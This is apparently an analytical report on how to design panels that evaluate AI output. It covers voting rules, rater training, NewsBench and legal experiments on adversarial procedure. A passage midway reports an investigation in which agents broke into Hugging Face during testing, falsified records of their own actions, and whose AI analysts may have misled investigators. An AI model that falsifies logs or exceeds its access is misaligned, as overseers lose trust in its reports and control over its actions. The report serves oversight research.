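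Thompson and Romaniega seem right about the theorem, which proves little beyond what it assumes. The simulation result has more support. Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes with groups of nine, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. But they also found that the "best" problem-solvers were just lucky. Because the values on the circle are random, the step lengths that work well on one circle don't predict which will work well on the next. When they gave neighbouring solutions similar values, so that skill carried over from one problem to another, groups of experts usually won.

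Skill at judging AI output probably carries over to some extent, since someone who is good at spotting invented court cases in one chatbot's answers should be good at spotting them in another's. That makes the original simulation a poor guide to how much skill an organiser should give up for variety, and the experimental evidence from people is thin. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* recounts a study by Krause and colleagues in which diversity beat ability when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same participants worked on an abstract statistical problem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*,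 thinks critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

### From searching to voting

Hong and Page's problem-solvers all value solutions in the same way, so when one finds an improvement, the rest accept it without a vote and carry on from there. In effect, one member's flag is enough for the group to act. A red team can work like this when anyone can check a problem someone has found, for example by running code and seeing that it deletes the wrong file. But a panel that must pass or flag an answer usually has to combine separate judgements, and its members may not recognise what a colleague has seen.

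The theorem cannot cover such verdicts, because its assumptions contradict each other when there are only two options, as *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy (2015)* shows. Suppose "flag" is the right verdict and "pass" the wrong one. The theorem assumes that somebody can improve on "pass", and the only improvement is "flag". That person never abandons a right answer, so they reach the right verdict from either starting point. But the theorem also assumes that nobody can do that.

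So the voting rule has to come in separately. The illustrative panel of four caught 70% of failures when homogeneous and 95% when mixed, but only because one flag was enough. Suppose instead that three of the four must agree. When all four can see a failure, the chance that at least three flag it is

$$4 \times 0.714^3 \times 0.286 + 0.714^4 \approx 0.677$$

The homogeneous panel can see 70% of failures, so it catches 0.7 × 0.677, or about 47%. On the mixed panel, a failure is visible to at least three members only if it lies outside both blind spots. Only 40% of failures do, so the panel catches 0.4 × 0.677, or about 27%. Even if every member caught everything outside their own blind spot, the mixed panel could not catch more than 40% of failures.

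A bridging rule requires agreement from people who usually disagree, as Community Notes does on the social network X. Here, each pair would have to supply at least one flag. Again, only the 40% of failures outside both blind spots can be flagged by both pairs, and each pair flags those with probability 0.918. The mixed panel therefore catches 0.4 × 0.918², or about 34%, of all failures.

Requiring more flags, however, reduces false alarms. Suppose each member of a four-member panel wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs, independently of the others. If one flag is enough, the panel raises a false alarm on 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of acceptable outputs. If three flags are needed, the rate falls to about 0.05%. Under the bridging rule, which requires a flag from each pair, the rate is about 1%, because each pair wrongly supplies a flag 9.75% of the time and both must do so.

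| Voting rule | Homogeneous panel catches | Mixed panel catches | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One flag is enough | 70% | 95% | 18.5% |
| Two of four must flag | 65% | 68% | 1.4% |
| Three of four must flag | 47% | 27% | 0.05% |
| Each pair must supply a flag | 59% | 34% | 1% |

(The homogeneous panel has no natural pairs, so its last figure comes from splitting it down the middle.)

Variety raises this panel's catch rate only when one member or one pair can get a failure flagged without the rest of the panel. The mixed panel's catch rate is 25 percentage points higher than the homogeneous panel's when one flag is enough, but only three points higher when two members must agree, and 20 points lower when three must agree. An organiser who recruits people for their different viewpoints and then takes a majority vote could discard the flags that the recruitment was meant to produce.

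The false-alarm column may understate how many false alarms majority voting would produce in practice, because like-minded people often make the same mistakes. If all four members of the homogeneous panel wrongly flagged the same 5% of outputs, the false-alarm rate would be 5% under every rule. A strict voting rule removes false alarms only when members make them separately, so it may reduce them more for a mixed panel. But if a single flag were enough, the mixed panel would raise more false alarms than the homogeneous one.

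### When the example gives a different answer

The calculation so far generously assumes that the mixed panel's two blind spots are completely separate. If half of each overlaps with the other and nothing else changes, nobody can see 15% of failures, only one pair can see another 30%, and all four reviewers can see the remaining 55%. If one flag is enough, the mixed panel then catches 0.3 × 0.918 + 0.55 × 0.993, or about 82%, instead of 95%. If three must agree, it catches 37% instead of 27%. The overlap roughly halves the benefit of variety under the first rule and the harm under the second. With complete overlap, the mixed panel would perform the same as the homogeneous one.

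An organiser can't work out the overlap from a list of members' backgrounds. Hong and Page distinguish identity diversity, such as differences in ethnicity, culture and training, from functional diversity, which is differences in how people see a problem and try to solve it. Their model covers only functional diversity. They warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust, even when the two kinds of diversity go together. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* also cautions that arguments for one kind of diversity may not support another. A panel that mirrors the national population might have a better claim to speak for the public but still have no one who notices what the others miss.

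A more direct approach would be to test candidates on outputs with known failures and choose people who miss different ones. The test covers only known failures, so the organiser would have to hope that these people also differ in which new failures they miss. Differences in how groups rate AI answers don't by themselves show that the groups miss different failures, since extra flags may be false alarms.

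Majority voting can also work well with a varied panel if only a few members have any given blind spot and the rest are reliable. Suppose each of four people misses a different 20% of failures and catches the rest. No failure is missed by more than one person, so at least three flag it, and the panel catches 100% even when three must agree. If all four missed the same 20%, the panel would catch 80%. The earlier panel did badly because both members of one pair missed the same failures and the other pair could not form a majority.

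The best-known mathematical support for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Under the theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. Panel members who share a blind spot don't judge independently, and they are not more likely to be right than wrong about failures that fall within it. Adding more members with the same blind spot therefore only makes the wrong verdict look better supported.

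In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf (2026) simulated teams of experts and diverse teams answering questions with two possible answers. Each team had nine members, each member consulted five sources of information, and the majority decided the team's answer. The experts relied on much the same good sources, so they were often wrong together, and a team of them did at most 1.7 percentage points better than its best member. The diverse teams drew on a wider range of sources, including some worse ones.

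Diverse teams did better when the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average, and expert teams did better at 55% and 60%. The result depended on how much more accurate individual experts were than members of the diverse teams. When that gap was below about 8 percentage points, diversity made up for it. Duijf expected that letting members share their evidence, instead of just their opinions, would often reverse the result in favour of diversity, but it hardly changed which team won. He also reports simulations by Keuschnigg and Ganser in which diversity mattered mainly when groups averaged numerical estimates, and much less when they picked the most popular of a few options.

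Members can lose their independence by following the same person, even if they started with different views. Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, models this with an opinion leader whom each voter copies with probability π. Otherwise voters rely on their own judgement, which favours the right option over any wrong one by a margin Δ*p*. Karge then compares two groups. One has better judgement, with a margin larger by λ, while members of the other are less likely to copy the leader, by an amount ε. In terms of the lowest success rate he can guarantee, the more independent group wins when

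$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\lambda(1 - \pi)}{\Delta p + 1}$$

Suppose voters have a margin of 0.4 and copy the leader 10% of the time. Training that raised the margin to 0.5 would help as much as cutting the copying rate by 0.1 × 0.9/1.4, or about 6.4 percentage points. A panel judging chatbots could reduce copying simply by having everyone record a verdict before a senior colleague speaks. The formula describes a worst case, in which the leader may be wrong, so it leaves out any benefit of following a leader who is usually right.

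### Sending a single flag to a second review

The usual way to keep the benefit of a single flag without as many false alarms is to review in two stages. Any member can flag an output, and a second reviewer or panel then decides whether it is a failure. Doctors similarly follow a positive screening test with a slower, more accurate one.

If 50 of 1,000 outputs are failures, the mixed panel flags about 47 of them, along with 176 of the 950 acceptable outputs. If the panel treated every flag as a final verdict, nearly four in five of those verdicts would be wrong. If a second reviewer instead examined the 223 or so flagged outputs, upholding 90% of the flags on real failures and dismissing 90% of the false alarms, the two stages together would catch about 43 failures and leave 18 false alarms. Requiring three of the original four panellists to agree would have caught about 14 failures, with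 less than one false alarm on average. An organiser who thought 18 false alarms too many could add a third stage or make the second more careful.

This only works if the second reviewer can recognise a failure once someone else points it out, which is often much easier than noticing it unaided. The accountant who missed the duplicated paracetamol can read both labels once the nurse explains the problem. If the nurse only marked the answer "unsafe", the accountant would still not know what to look for, so the flag should come with a reason.

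Suppose the second reviewer shares one pair's blind spot and cannot recognise those failures even with an explanation. The reviewer then dismisses every flag on them, and the two stages catch about 30 of the 50 failures. A homogeneous panel whose blind spot this reviewer shares would catch about 31, so one unsuitable reviewer can cancel the whole benefit of a varied first stage. Sending the flag back to the original four for a majority vote has the same weakness, unless the people who raised it can persuade the others.

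The second stage might also make people readier to speak up, because a flag is no longer enough to condemn anything. That matters if panel members often have doubts they don't act on, as the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos did. But people may flag too much when a wrong flag has no consequences for them, and a tired reviewer with hundreds of cases may start dismissing flags by habit. It would help to record how many of each member's flags the reviewer upholds, as long as the organiser didn't drop members merely for raising flags that nobody else raised. Such a member could be careless or could be the only person who sees a whole class of failures, and the organiser can use the record to tell which only if the reviewer can recognise those failures.

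When reviewers disagree about which standard to apply, such as whether a chatbot may take sides on the death penalty, a second look at the answer won't settle the disagreement.

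## The case for trained raters applying one standard

Supporters of trained raters would settle that disagreement before anyone rates an answer. They want the organiser to write down what counts as a failure, teach it to every rater and test whether each one can apply it. A rater's politics should then matter much less, because nobody is asking for the rater's own opinion.

A written standard can also give every rater access to one person's knowledge. For example, a nurse who helps write it can include an instruction to compare the active ingredients of all the medicines a chatbot recommends together. A rater who is an accountant can then notice when two of the medicines contain paracetamol.

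Suppose training removes the 30% blind spot that all four members of the homogeneous panel shared, but each still misses 29% of failures through tiredness or haste. The panel now catches 99% of failures if one flag is enough and 68% if three members must agree. The mixed panel caught 95% and 27% under the same rules. Training also helps when three must agree, because all four members learn to recognise the same failures. But if the people who wrote the standard had the same blind spot, the panel still catches only 70% and 47%.

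### Enforcing a rule or recording beliefs

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking people to label text. In prescriptive labelling, the organiser writes one rule and raters apply it, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views and the organiser records how those views vary. An organiser who doesn't choose one gets labels that neither follow a single rule nor measure the raters' opinions.

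To show the difference, they randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second decided whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to help them. The third answered the second group's question with only a short definition. Agreement was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third. (The measure was Fleiss' kappa, which uses the same scale as alpha.)

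The third group's result is the most useful for anyone running a panel. Asking people to apply a criterion made no difference until the criterion came with detailed instructions. A company that gives its raters a one-line definition of "harmful" and finds that they disagree may have given them too little guidance. It would still need to examine the rating data to tell whether the disagreement was error. People in the second group may have kept their own views and set them aside while rating, and if the guidelines were wrong about a post, most of the group would have made the same mistake.

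When two raters disagree under a prescriptive scheme, either somebody has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the organiser can fix both problems. Under a descriptive scheme, the organiser cannot tell a careless label from a minority opinion. Descriptive labelling also needs far more raters than the usual panel has. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item.

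A panel checking whether a chatbot obeyed its developer's published rules therefore needs prescriptive labelling. Descriptive labelling is better for deciding what the rules should be, as when OpenAI compared the public's rankings with its Model Spec. An organiser could first ask a broad sample whether a chatbot should be allowed to take sides on the death penalty, then choose a rule and train raters to apply it. Agreement among the raters would not show whether the public liked the rule.

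Detailed criteria can hinder raters who only need to decide which of two answers is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of judging legal work: scoring it against a written rubric and choosing the better of two pieces. On a measure based on single judgements, choosing scored 0.669 and the rubric 0.542, and choosing took less than half the time. The pattern held for people and AI graders. A panel ruling on whether an answer broke a specific rule still has to consult the rule, but these results are a reason not to turn every judgement of quality into a checklist.

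### Forum AI's case for experts

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, argues that hard political questions call for expertise as well as a rule. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* gives the example of an answer about Iranian nuclear negotiations. To judge whether such an answer fairly presents the strongest competing arguments, a rater has to know those arguments, and the typical member of a crowd doesn't. Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to expect a larger crowd of such people to do better.

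The company also objects to choosing experts mainly by party. It accepts that bipartisan representation "certainly matters", but it cares more about finding independent thinkers who understand positions they don't hold, and warns that a "perfectly balanced nose count" can undermine that. A panel of five committed conservatives and five committed liberals would look balanced, but might include nobody who could judge whether an answer had put the other side's case well.

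Forum AI has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that the company sells evaluations for a monthly fee, that some of its experts are paid and others hold shares, and that the venture fund of the AI company Perplexity has invested in it. Forum AI also advertises experts from both parties, including Larry Summers, a former Democratic Treasury secretary, and Kevin McCarthy, a former Republican House speaker. It deliberately mixes professions too. For a story about a disputed military strike, it wants a former policymaker, an investigative journalist and an academic, because each "catches distortions the others might miss". This applies the argument for varied viewpoints to people who have already passed a test of skill.

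The research behind the company's method supports relying on experts only under certain conditions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites Kahneman and Klein's finding that expert intuition is reliable where a field has regular patterns and practitioners get enough feedback to learn them. A fact-checker who makes a mistake may have to publish a correction, but nobody can give an editor equally firm proof that an answer about the death penalty was slanted. Goldfarb and colleagues try to make judgement more reliable by turning it into explicit steps, and cite older research in which simple rules often beat clinicians' unstructured judgement.

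### How NewsBench divides the work

NewsBench is Forum AI's test of how chatbots handle news and politics. One of its authors, Andrew Hall, asked members of the public to judge slant in his earlier study. NewsBench starts from experts instead, on the grounds that neither opinion polls nor untrained crowds provide a validated standard for judging news answers.

Forum AI first interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and former officials about how they judge an answer, and used the interviews to write standards for neutrality, factual accuracy and source quality. Other specialists then labelled about 2,500 items independently. When they disagreed, a senior expert decided. When both sides of a disagreement seem reasonable, the company's general method allows a larger group to decide, by majority vote if necessary. Finally, engineers adjusted a set of AI judges until their verdicts matched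 the experts' labels closely enough.

The neutrality standard begins with what the user asked for. If a user requests the case for abolishing the death penalty, a neutral chatbot writes it rather than refusing. If the user asks whether the United States should abolish it, the answer must present both sides without steering the user towards either. The Alibaba answer would presumably fail this standard, for reasons that both raters imagined at the start of this report would recognise.

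Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes 3,136 prompts and 12,542 "expert-judged" responses from four chatbots, but AI judges scored those responses. People wrote the standards and labelled the smaller set used to adjust and test the judges. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) report how well the experts agreed with one another on test items and how well the AI judges matched the experts' final labels. They measure that match with F1, which combines the share of a judge's labels that are right with the share of cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect match.

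| Judgement | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge's match with experts (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether a factual claim is true | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Whether an answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The launch post advertises 86% agreement with the experts, which is accurate for the neutrality judge but not for the judge of factual claims. Its headline result is that about 90% of answers on the midterm elections had a material flaw. An answer counts as flawed if it fails on any one of accuracy, neutrality or use of state-controlled sources, and this one-flag rule produces extra false alarms.

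Experts agreed least about facts, and most of their disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the United Nations Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ over how much evidence "most" requires. The neutrality standard, by contrast, had a flowchart for its hard cases. Detailed steps can evidently produce more agreement about a contested value than a looser rule does about a fact, so the 0.72 agreement on neutrality doesn't prove that the experts found the right definition.

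The experts' labels had mistakes too. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was truly ambiguous.

AI judges may also share blind spots with the models they rate, a risk described in *RADAR* (2026). NewsBench's factuality judge ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was also one of the four chatbots tested, and it did best on facts, with a false claim in 9% of its answers against 25% for the runner-up. That lead may well be genuine, because the judge could search the web. *RADAR* also used two AI judges and found that neither favoured a particular model, though one was more lenient than the other. Still, a model that has learned a false claim could both write it and approve it. Scoring the same answers with another company's model would be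 a simple check.

### Skill and access in a technical investigation

Finding out what a large group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) did over several days is much harder than reading a chatbot's answer about voter ID laws, which anyone can do. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how much the investigators' findings depended on which records they had.

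OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more. On the second visit, the investigators tested whether these were complete by taking 100 random messages between agents and looking for the author of each in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts and the coverage to just over 90%.

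With the bigger set, the investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, all apparently small tests. An earlier search for deception had missed this.

When records are missing, everyone on a panel misses the same failures. If failures were spread evenly through the agents' activity, a panel with the first 285 or so transcripts could have caught about 30% of them at most, regardless of its size or its members' beliefs. Discovering the gap took technical skill. A politically balanced panel that didn't think to trace the messages might have assumed it had seen everything.

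Even these investigators could read only a small part of the material. They gave most of it to AI analysts, one of which missed a large amount of data for some time before anyone noticed. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR could not rule out that its analysts had misled it on purpose.

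The investigators' skill didn't give them control over the terms, either. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information, though METR says the report notes anything else important that OpenAI removed. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions but says that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting. Someone acting for Hugging Face would have had less reason for restraint and a strong reason to demand the missing transcripts, but OpenAI might never have let them in. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious.

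### Who writes the standard

Training gives raters the guideline writers' blind spots along with their knowledge. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief to enforce can shut out minority views if marginalised people have no part in choosing it. No set of guidelines covers every case, and raters will sometimes fall back on their own judgement, so Röttger and colleagues recommend a varied group of raters even when everyone applies the same rule.

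A different group might have made some of NewsBench's choices differently. NewsBench classes Al Jazeera as state-controlled, alongside Russia's RT and China's Xinhua, but treats the BBC as independent despite its state funding. There are arguments for this distinction, but a panel with more journalists from the Middle East might not have accepted them. NewsBench also measures political lean only in terms of the American left and right. If an answer seemed fair to both American parties but slanted to most readers in India, the measure could not record that slant. Wilde and colleagues plan to add a comparison of Western and non-Western perspectives. Until they do, an AI judge that copies the experts perfectly will repeat the omission across all of the roughly 12,500 responses.

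The same chatbots can do much better under another organisation's standard. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia in a test by NPR and the news-rating company NewsGuard. NewsBench marks down citations of state-controlled outlets, and found at least one in 35% of answers to foreign policy questions. A chatbot that cited Xinhua to correct it could pass the NPR and NewsGuard test but lose marks on NewsBench, however well trained the raters were.

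Goldfarb and colleagues concede that an equally qualified panel might have set materially different targets. They could test this by having two panels with different outlooks write standards separately, then counting the answers that receive different verdicts under the two standards. Röttger and colleagues see a visible rule that people can challenge as one of the main advantages of prescriptive labelling, but Forum AI publishes only the main principles of its neutrality standard, not the full flowcharts. Outsiders could also look for omissions if they had the full text.

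Training and access matter most for failures that people already know how to recognise, such as an invented court case or a falsified log. Choosing raters by outlook adds little for these failures and could make the panel less skilled. For a value-laden failure such as the death penalty answer, training makes verdicts consistent only after somebody has chosen the rule, so varied or opposed people are most useful in choosing it. No rule covers a failure that nobody has thought of, and raters trained to look only for listed failures may be worse at noticing a new one. An organiser could let raters flag anything that seems wrong but breaks no written rule, and send those flags to the people who revise the standard.

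## Experiments on opposed advocates before a judge

Laboratory experiments can test whether opposed advocates search harder than neutral investigators, and whether hearing both sides protects a judge from deciding too soon. Psychologists began running them before economists had built most of their models. John Thibaut, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, and Laurens Walker, a law professor there, ran several in the 1970s. They concluded that adversarial procedure was better at establishing facts and combating bias (Crombag 2003, *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*), but the individual experiments support a narrower conclusion.

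In almost all of these experiments, opposed advocates present evidence to a judge who has no side. The results are therefore better evidence about having a developer and a challenger argue before a panel than about choosing panel members who oppose each other.

### A judge who already expects guilt

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Allan Lind gave college students a case about a tavern brawl. The defendant had fought back against a man who assaulted him, and the students had to decide whether he had used more force than the law of self-defence allows. They heard fifty short statements of fact, half helpful to the defendant and half damaging. Beforehand, the researchers had led some students to expect that he was guilty.

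Some students heard two presenters, seated at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", each read one side's facts. Others heard one person read all fifty facts, sorted into the same two groups. Among students with no prior expectation, the number of presenters made no reliable difference to the verdict. Students who expected guilt convicted more often when they heard only one presenter. The difference was largest partway through, when that presenter had read only the damaging facts. This fits Fuller's claim about judges who settle on a theory too early. Using two opposed presenters might also help a panel that had read a week of headlines about a chatbot scandal.

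Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, accepted the result but denied that the experiment had compared the adversarial and inquisitorial systems. An inquisitorial judge investigates by reading the file, asking witnesses to tell their story and following up whatever seems odd. The students could not ask questions under either procedure, so the "inquisitorial" version lacked the one feature that might have made it work. They also had no evidence to weigh, because the researchers gave them facts to accept as true. Damaska thought the exercise was more like hearing two closing speeches than hearing a trial.

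He also pointed out that the case had no right answer. The students who resisted the expectation of guilt may have been wrong. Reducing false convictions is a different aim from reducing mistakes overall. For a panel judging a chatbot, the first corresponds to raising fewer false alarms and the second to being right more often. Two presenters might make a suspicious panel flag fewer acceptable answers but miss more failures, and the 1972 experiment cannot separate those effects. With exactly 25 facts on each side, a small prejudice could also tip the verdict when it might not in a more lopsided case.

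Damaska proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime, list every fact that a careful viewer could observe and show the film to witnesses. Some judges would then question the witnesses themselves, guided by a file. Others would listen while opposing lawyers examined witnesses they had prepared. Each judge would write down what they thought had happened, and the researchers would check the answers against the film. An AI version might be easier to build, because researchers could replace the film with a log of an AI agent's actions and plant failures in the log.

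### What partisans look for and what they leave out

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the lawyers rather than the judge. They had 104 first-year law students investigate a similar brawl by buying facts in five rounds. Each extra fact cost more points than the last, and the students believed that leftover points would increase their pay. Half the students represented a client and expected to earn more if the client won. The other half had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers also controlled how many of each student's facts were favourable.

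| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Facts bought by partisans | Facts bought by neutral students |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

(These are averages across students who believed their opponent was partisan and students who believed the opponent was neutral. For two neutral students, the researchers simply picked a side to count as "favoured".)

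Partisans searched harder than neutral students when the facts were unfavorable to their side (top row), which is the only statistically reliable difference in the table. Lind and colleagues suggest that neutral investigators stop once they are confident about what happened, while partisans stop once their case looks good enough to win.

Rewarding a challenger for winning the verdict is useful when the early evidence is misleading. If the first transcripts make a dangerous chatbot look safe, the challenger has a reason to keep looking when a neutral reviewer might stop. But a challenger who finds one shocking failure early may have enough to win and may leave others undiscovered. An organiser who wants a full list of failures would have to reward the challenger for each one, not only for the verdict.

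The neutral students' behaviour is also some evidence against the economic argument that people won't search both sides without a large bonus. They bought about twenty facts each, even though the facts used up points and could earn them nothing. Perhaps people will do that for an hour in a laboratory but not for months in a job.

When the time came to present the facts, neutral students passed on roughly the mix they had found. Partisans left out nearly everything that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues then matched students into pairs to see what a judge would have received. The number of distinct facts hardly varied, from about 18 to 20 per pair, with no reliable difference between the systems. The balance of those facts did change:

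| Who presents the facts | Balance found | Balance reaching the judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two neutral students | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| One partisan, with the weaker case, and one neutral | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| One partisan and one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One partisan, with the stronger case, and one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |

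(Where there is one partisan, the left-hand number is that partisan's share.)

Two partisans made a lopsided case look more balanced, because the one with the weaker side collected more facts. Whether that helps depends on why the facts were lopsided. If the investigators had happened to find an unrepresentative batch, the extra searching partly corrected the error, whereas the neutral pair passed it on to the judge uncorrected. If 25–75 was the true balance, the partisans misled the judge in favour of the weaker side.

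The last row resembles a common arrangement for AI, in which a company argues for its own product before a neutral reviewer. If three-quarters of the evidence about a chatbot were favourable and the reviewer behaved like the neutral students, a panel would see a record that was 88% favourable. With a partisan challenger instead, the record would be about 64% favourable. The errors are similar in size (13 points and 11 points), but a panel worried about missing failures should prefer the second.

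No judge heard the evidence or gave a verdict in this experiment, so Lind and colleagues could not tell whether a judge would have recognised that the facts were selected. A sensible judge might give a partisan's facts less weight than a neutral party's. The researchers also formed the pairs afterwards from students who had worked in separate cubicles, so the students could not react to what a real opponent did.

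Human testimony, unlike a bought fact, may change depending on who obtains it. In two experiments published in 1980, students watched a filmed fight and then talked to other students playing lawyers. When they testified a week after watching it, those interviewed by a partisan lawyer leaned towards that lawyer's client, and this affected how other people assigned responsibility. But partisan lawyers who scored low on a measure of manipulativeness often ended up with testimony that hurt their own client. A panel can avoid this problem when its evidence is a stored chatbot log, which doesn't change when an advocate reads it. The problem would remain when injured users or employees describe what they remember, but an organiser could record their accounts before either side spoke to them.

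Partisans may mislead themselves as well. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role shifts lawyers' own reading of the evidence towards the side they represent. A similar bias may explain an odd result from 1973, in which partisans who faced another partisan passed on slightly more damaging facts than those who faced a neutral opponent. Lind and colleagues suspected that the partisans had mistaken those facts for helpful ones.

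### When only the developer knows

The law students could all buy from the same stock of facts, whereas an AI developer knows about tests that nobody outside the company has heard of. Block and colleagues (2000) studied a dispute in which the party who ought to lose, "Mr. Wrong", knew a hidden fact that would discredit him. In their adversarial version, the two parties controlled which facts were revealed, and the referee stayed passive until the verdict. In their inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses. Unlike the 1972 experiment, this one gave the neutral investigator real power to investigate, and each dispute had a party who deserved to win.

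When only Mr. Wrong knew about the hidden fact, the inquisitorial referee uncovered more and decided more accurately. When the researchers gave Mr. Wrong's opponent, "Mr. Right", a clue about the fact, the opposed parties did better.

This is probably the most useful courtroom result for designing AI oversight. A developer whose chatbot failed an unpublished test is in the position of Mr. Wrong. A challenger who doesn't know about the test can only ask broad questions, which the developer can answer without mentioning it. A neutral investigator with the right to question staff and search files has a better chance of finding it. But if the challenger knows that the developer ran a test on dieting advice in March and never published the result, it can ask for that result and point out any refusal to the panel.

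An organiser can supply clues like this without giving the challenger all the company's secrets. For example, the developer could publish a dated list of every safety test it ran, without the results, and report the number of serious incidents each month. A neutral auditor would have to check that the list is complete, as METR's investigators did with OpenAI's transcripts. Once the auditor has established what records exist, the opposed parties could argue about what they mean.

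Shin's model predicts that when the decisive fact stays hidden, judges who hear opposed parties will rule more accurately than inquisitorial judges, because they can treat the better-informed party's silence as evidence against that party. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) found that people judging such cases did not reason this way. Judges who had heard opposed parties were more inclined to split the disputed money equally. In the published version, *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004), inquisitorial judges were also more accurate in these cases, contrary to Shin's prediction.

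The earlier example of the user who complains about a data leak shows how much depends on the judge's reasoning. The arbitrator counted silence against the developer and so was wrong in only 5% of cases. But neither side proves anything in 40% of cases, and an arbitrator who tossed a coin each time that happened would be wrong in 20% of cases overall, no better than the neutral investigator.

A panel that tends to compromise might respond to missing safety evidence by allowing a release with a warning label. The organiser could prevent this by putting the developer's burden of proof in writing beforehand.

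Unequal costs can widen the gap in knowledge between advocates. In the laboratory experiment behind *Information Gatekeepers*, opposed parties paid to collect evidence. They mostly behaved as the theory predicted, collecting more when their own costs were low and when their opponent's were high. If a developer can test its chatbot cheaply but a challenger has to pay for every query, both sides' costs would encourage the developer to collect more evidence and the challenger to collect less.

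### Experts who gain by misleading the judge

Many economic models assume that a party can hide evidence but cannot lie, whereas Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, allowed lying. They recruited 324 students to answer mathematics questions from a university entrance test. Each question had two possible answers and a sixty-second time limit. A student won 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each question, the researchers showed the correct answer to two randomly chosen students, the "experts", who then recommended an answer to everyone else. One expert earned money for each student who answered correctly, and the other for each who answered incorrectly. The students knew this but did not know which expert was which.

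In theory, they should have ignored both experts. Boudreau and McCubbins compared them with students who had worked alone, and estimated how much each arrangement raised the chance of a correct answer:

| Arrangement | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Opposed experts with no other rules | 14 |
| 50% chance that the researchers correct any false statement | 23 |
| The same, with a $1 fine for experts caught lying | 46 |
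| Experts exchange reasons | 44 |
| $1 fine for every lie | 51 |
| $15 fine for every lie | 56 |

The 14-point gain from opposition alone is borderline statistically significant, and it came from the questions on which both experts told the truth. Students seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed must be right. That assumption worked because both experts knew the answer and there were only two cases in which both lied. It would be a poor rule for a panel when a developer and a challenger agree that a chatbot is safe, since neither may know about a fault.

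Fines worked well even when they were small. An expert could gain as much as $5.50 by misleading eleven students, yet when a fine was certain, $1 increased honesty about as much as $15. If a panel could reliably detect false statements, it might not need to punish them severely. With AI, the difficulty would be detecting them, because the researchers already knew every answer, whereas a panel often needs the parties' evidence to work it out.

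The results were more encouraging when the experts had to explain their answers and could reply to each other. The expert paid to mislead lied every time and the other always told the truth, so the students never saw them agree. The students still did much better than those working alone, which suggests that they could recognise the better argument. A student can check a step in a mathematical argument in a minute. A panel could similarly check whether a chatbot's code deletes the wrong file, but it has no comparable way to check whether the chatbot's answer about the death penalty is fair.

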